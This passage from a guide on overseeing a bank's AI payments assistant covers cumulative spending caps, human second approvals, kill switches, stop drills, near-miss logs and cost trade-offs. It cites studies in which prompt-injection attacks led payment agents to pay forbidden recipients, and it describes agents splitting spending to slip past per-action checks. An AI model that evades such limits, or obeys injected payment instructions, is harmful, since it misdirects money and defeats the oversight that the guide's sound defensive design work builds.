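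Germany's state development bank, KfW, made a similar mistake with much larger sums. In February 2017, a programmer's configuration error made its software pay four other banks repeatedly, for a total of €5 billion, or perhaps €6 billion, according to DW's *Germany's 'dumbest bank' makes new payment blunder* (2017). KfW said that its own staff spotted the fault at once and that the banks returned the money immediately, though a German newspaper reported that the central bank had alerted KfW to the fault. A daily limit for each recipient would have contained KfW's error because only four banks received the money, but it would have been useless at Santander, where the payments went to thousands of people and companies.

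The assistant therefore needs several cumulative limits:

| What the limit covers | Level | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| One payment | £1 million | A £30 million payment |
| One instruction | One payment only | Duplicates |
| All payments to one payee in any 24 hours | £1 million | A large sum split into small ones |
| All payments to new payees in any 24 hours | £1 million | Many small payments to wrong accounts |
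| All payments in any hour | £1 million above forecast | A fault spread over many established payees |

A single limit of £1 million a day on all payments would not work, because the assistant legitimately moves about £17 million a day and would reach the limit in an hour and a half. Some payees, such as the tax office, receive more than £1 million on an ordinary day and need their own limits. When the assistant reaches a cumulative limit, it stops until a person restarts it, because otherwise a fault could cost another £1 million each day.

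*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) explains why better checks on single actions can't replace such limits. In one example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three $90 purchases in one day, spending $270, and each purchase passes the $100 check. Even a perfectly accurate check on each purchase can't catch this, because it has no information about the earlier purchases. Someone has to add a separate check that keeps a running total.

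The running total must also count all payments to the same supplier together. If one supplier appears in the records under three names, the assistant could pay it £3 million in a day without reaching the limit. Kurady and colleagues give another example, in which an insurer's software checks an amount too early. It compares a customer's past losses of $210,000 with a limit of $250,000, but a later document adds $75,000, taking the total over the limit. A payments system should therefore check the final amount just before the money leaves. Most of the paper's writers work for an AI governance company, and their cases are invented, but neither fact affects the arithmetic.

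*SoK* (2026), a review of research on payments between AI agents, adds that several agents can split spending so that each stays within its own rules. If the bank runs ten copies of the assistant, they must share one set of limits, because ten separate limits of £1 million would allow a loss of £10 million.

Timing creates two further gaps. With a limit per calendar day, the assistant could send £1 million just before midnight and £1 million just after, so the bank applies the limit to the total sent over the previous 24 hours instead. Two payments made at the same moment can also exceed the limit. If £1 million remains and two payments of £600,000 arrive at once, both may pass because neither has yet been deducted from the remaining amount. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for AI agents, avoids this by checking the limit and reserving the money in a single step. It applies rolling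 daily, weekly and monthly budgets, and can require a person to review the first payment an agent makes.

These limits still miss small errors that repeat. An error that misdirects £20,000 a day stays below all of them and costs £1 million in 50 days. Separate software should therefore run every night and compare each payment with its original instruction.

The limits belong in fixed software between the assistant and the payment system. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), the largest test of this arrangement, used a simulated bank to replay 4,371 attacks from a public hacking contest against payment agents built on 14 language models. The agents paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 trials with no outside check, and in none of 69,297 trials with a fixed check on each transfer. They still made payments in 25,370 of the checked trials. In an earlier test, the check took a median of 53 milliseconds.

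Uchibeke works for the company that makes the check, but has released the data. Many of the trials reused attacks from the same contest session, so the effective sample is closer to the 790 sessions they came from. For that sample, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.38% on the chance that a session contains a successful attack. This is reassuring about the check on recipients, but the experiment included no ordinary customers, so it could not show how often the check would block a valid payment. A permitted recipient can also receive the wrong amount, or money that nobody authorised.

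### Step 3: Decide what people must see

The bank can now choose which payments need a second approval. It picks the 0.2% that could lose the most, mainly the largest payments and sizeable first payments to new accounts. If each takes ten minutes to check against the original instruction, the work comes to

1,000,000 × 0.002 × 10 minutes ≈ 333 hours a month

That takes about three people, if each can spend 120 hours a month on reviews. Suppose a cautious manager also wants people to review the 1% of payments that a detector rates as most suspicious. This adds about 1,667 hours a month, and the team grows from three people to 17.

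The cap determines whether the extra reviews are worthwhile. They cost about £67,000 a month at £40 an hour. Suppose the detector flags 90% of the payments behind large losses and reviewers catch 70% of those. Without a cap, the reviews would save about £1.9 million a month. With the cap, only £100,000 of expected loss remains, so the reviews save at most £63,000, slightly less than they cost. A bank that sets its limits first can have people review far fewer payments.

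Bank of America believes a human should approve money every time it leaves an account, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. That policy concerns agents that work for the bank's customers, who could approve their own payments with a tap on a phone, but the bank's own staff could not approve a million payments a month.

The bank also needs to decide what stops the assistant altogether. An error count would barely register a £30 million mistake, so in this design the possible loss sets the response:

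| Event | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 small errors in a month | Staff correct and record them | Payments team |
| More than 1,100 small errors in a month | Staff investigate within a day while the assistant keeps running | Payments manager |
| One wrong payment that could have lost £10,000 to £100,000 | Staff take over that kind of payment within 15 minutes | Duty manager |
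| One wrong payment that could have lost more than £100,000, even if a limit or a reviewer caught it | The assistant stops within seconds | Software |
| A cumulative limit reached | The assistant stops within seconds | Software |

The figure of 1,100 is about three standard deviations above the usual 1,000, so chance would rarely produce it. A payment that exceeds a limit but matches its instruction isn't an error, and it goes to a person. If the payment doesn't match its instruction, the assistant has nearly caused a serious loss, and the same fault may affect the next payment.

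*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea inside the agent, giving it one risk budget for a whole task. Before each step, the system samples several possible outcomes, scores the risk of each and averages only the worst, with the most weight on the very worst. If this average exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the step and tries another. After about three failed attempts, it gives a fixed safe reply and ends the task.

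Suppose 19 of 20 sampled outcomes have a risk score of 1 and the other has a score of 50. The plain average is 3.45, which is within the remaining budget of 20. The average of the two worst outcomes is 25.5, which exceeds the budget, so the system rejects the step.

In tests with GPT-5.2, attacks written into the user's request succeeded 69.8% of the time without a defence and 48.4% with this one. The attack success rate was 77.8% when the researchers replaced the tail measure with a plain average and 81.3% when they removed the shared budget, so both parts seem to matter. But nearly half of the attacks still worked against the full defence, and smaller budgets made the system reject more harmless steps. The risk scores also come partly from a language model, which can be wrong. The method could help choose which payments to send to a person, but it cannot replace a hard limit.

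People still need the power to stop the assistant when no trigger has fired. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent's unexpected actions can be hard to spot as they happen and that the problems can compound if the agent keeps running. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, wants banks to decide in advance who can intervene. In this design, any member of the payments team may stop the assistant without asking permission, and the duty manager must decide whether to stop it within five minutes of a serious alert. Restarting takes two people, one of them from the risk department, because stopping should be easier than restarting when the cause is unknown.

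At its normal rate, the assistant makes about 116 payments in five minutes, worth £58,000 in total, so a short delay before a person responds is tolerable. If a fault sends money much faster, payments will reach a cumulative limit and stop automatically.

Staff will hesitate to stop the assistant if nothing can replace it. Suppose 90% of the roughly 33,000 payments it makes on an average day repeat an earlier payment to the same account for a similar amount. Simple software with fixed rules can make those under the same limits, but it must not depend on the same AI model, or both may fail together. Of the other 3,300 payments, perhaps 200 can't wait until the next day, and at ten minutes each they need about 33 hours of work. That is more than the three reviewers can do, so the bank must train several other people and use them regularly.

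### Step 4: Test the oversight

The design assumes that reviewers catch most bad payments. A bank can check this with seeded tests. Suppose it plants 50 wrong payments in a month and reviewers miss 15. The measured miss rate is 30%, but with only 50 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 44%.

The cap makes that range matter less. If reviewers checked every payment behind the remaining £100,000 of expected loss, their misses would cost between £19,000 and £44,000 a month. Without the cap, their misses would cost between £570,000 and £1.3 million a month.

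An overall miss rate can hide a high miss rate on the errors the bank cares about most. Perhaps only ten of the 50 planted payments were large, and the reviewers missed eight of them. The bank should therefore plant mostly errors that could be very costly, and report the results for those errors separately. It also has to mark planted payments so that they don't set off the automatic stop.

Hard limits are easier to test than people because fixed software gives the same result each time. A tester can use a copy of the system to try a payment of £1,000,001, several smaller payments that together exceed the limit, two payments at the same instant, and payments to one supplier under two spellings of its name. The bank should repeat these tests after every change to the software, even those that seem unrelated.

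A stop drill tests the people and the kill switch together. The risk department sends a realistic alert without warning the payments team, then times the response. Suppose staff take two minutes to notice the alert, nine to agree on what to do and one to stop the assistant. A real fault misdirecting £50,000 a minute would misdirect £600,000 in those 12 minutes, compared with £250,000 if staff met the five-minute target. Most of the delay came from the discussion, and a faster alarm would save two minutes at most. The bank would do better to write down which alerts require a stop and make clear that it won't penalise anyone for stopping the assistant in good faith.

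Each drill should continue until the replacement process has made real payments, because stopping the agent is only half of the procedure. Drills also need to be frequent, because after four successful drills in a year, the bank can say with 95% confidence only that a drill would fail less than 53% of the time. Twelve successful drills lower that limit to 22%.

The bank should also keep a log of near misses. Each entry records how much the error could have cost, which control caught it and which earlier controls had failed. If the assistant's own check catches a wrong £30 million payment, several later controls could still have stopped it. But if the payment gets as far as the hard limit, no other control was left to prevent the loss, and the entry should go to senior managers the same day.

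The log also helps the bank estimate how often large errors occur, which is difficult because they are so rare. Since the limits block these payments, the bank can count attempted £30 million errors without losing the money. If the log shows two in a year of 12 million payments, the best estimate is one in 6 million, though the plausible range is wide, from about one in 50 million to one in 1.7 million.

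People will fill in the log honestly only if honest entries don't count against them. A team that loses its bonus whenever the assistant stops has a reason to record a £150,000 near miss as £90,000. Someone outside the team should check the amounts, and when reports rise, the bank should consider whether reporting has improved before concluding that performance has worsened.

### What the design costs

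Limits and approvals delay valid payments. *APEX* (2026) tested spending rules for agents that pay for online services. The rules cut total spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded. The researchers describe the blocking as intentional, because the blocked requests would have exceeded the budget. Even an intentional block can harm a customer, such as a company whose wages don't go out. The design here delays far fewer payments, about 2,000 a month, but three reviewers would fall behind on a busy day. At three times the usual volume, they would have nearly 48 hours of work, so many of those payments would wait until the next day unless other staff helped.

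The next table adds up the costs. It assumes £5 of inconvenience for each delayed payment and four false stops a year at £25,000 each. It does not count any benefit from what the reviewers catch.

| Expected cost a month | Without the design | With the design |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Large errors | £3,000,000 | £100,000 |
| Second approvals | – | £13,000 |
| Delays to valid payments | – | £10,000 |
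| False stops | – | £8,000 |
| Seeded tests, drills and the log | – | £10,000 |
| Total | £3,020,000 | £161,000 |

The controls cost £41,000 a month and save £2.9 million if large errors occur once in 10 million payments, but the bank doesn't know the true rate. At one in a billion, the saving is only £29,000 and the design loses money on average. It breaks even at about one in 700 million. Below that rate, a bank might still buy it as insurance if a £30 million loss would do lasting damage. The second approvals cost about £23,000 a month, including the delays they cause, so they are worth keeping on cost alone if they catch at least 23% of the remaining large losses.

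The table leaves out one effect of false alarms, which is that after four needless stops in a year, staff may press to raise the thresholds. They will sometimes be right, but the risk department should decide, and any increase should expire unless someone renews it.

A more basic objection is that the severity figures are partly guesses. A bank can calculate what a £1 million payment to the wrong account might cost, but it can only guess at the cost of a lawsuit, or of a family losing its house because a payment went astray. Precise scores can make these guesses look like measurements. Broad bands help because staff can often agree that an error belongs between £10,000 and £100,000 when they can't agree on an exact figure. The bank can also check whether a different guess would change its decision. If the largest errors cost £3 million instead of £30 million, the cap would still save £200,000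 a month, several times the cost of the controls. If they cost £1.2 million, the cap would save only £20,000 a month, and the controls would no longer pay for themselves.

Concentrating on severe errors can also lead a bank to neglect small ones. Small errors affect 12,000 payments a year, and once the cap is in place they make up a sixth of the expected cost of errors, up from less than 1%. A missing £20 matters little to the bank, but it can make a customer's rent payment fail, and the harm is worse if it happens to the same customers every month. A manager who answers only for severe errors has no reason to fix this. The bank should keep the limit of 1,100 small errors a month, count repeat errors for each customer, and treat a customer's tenth £20 error as more serious than the first.
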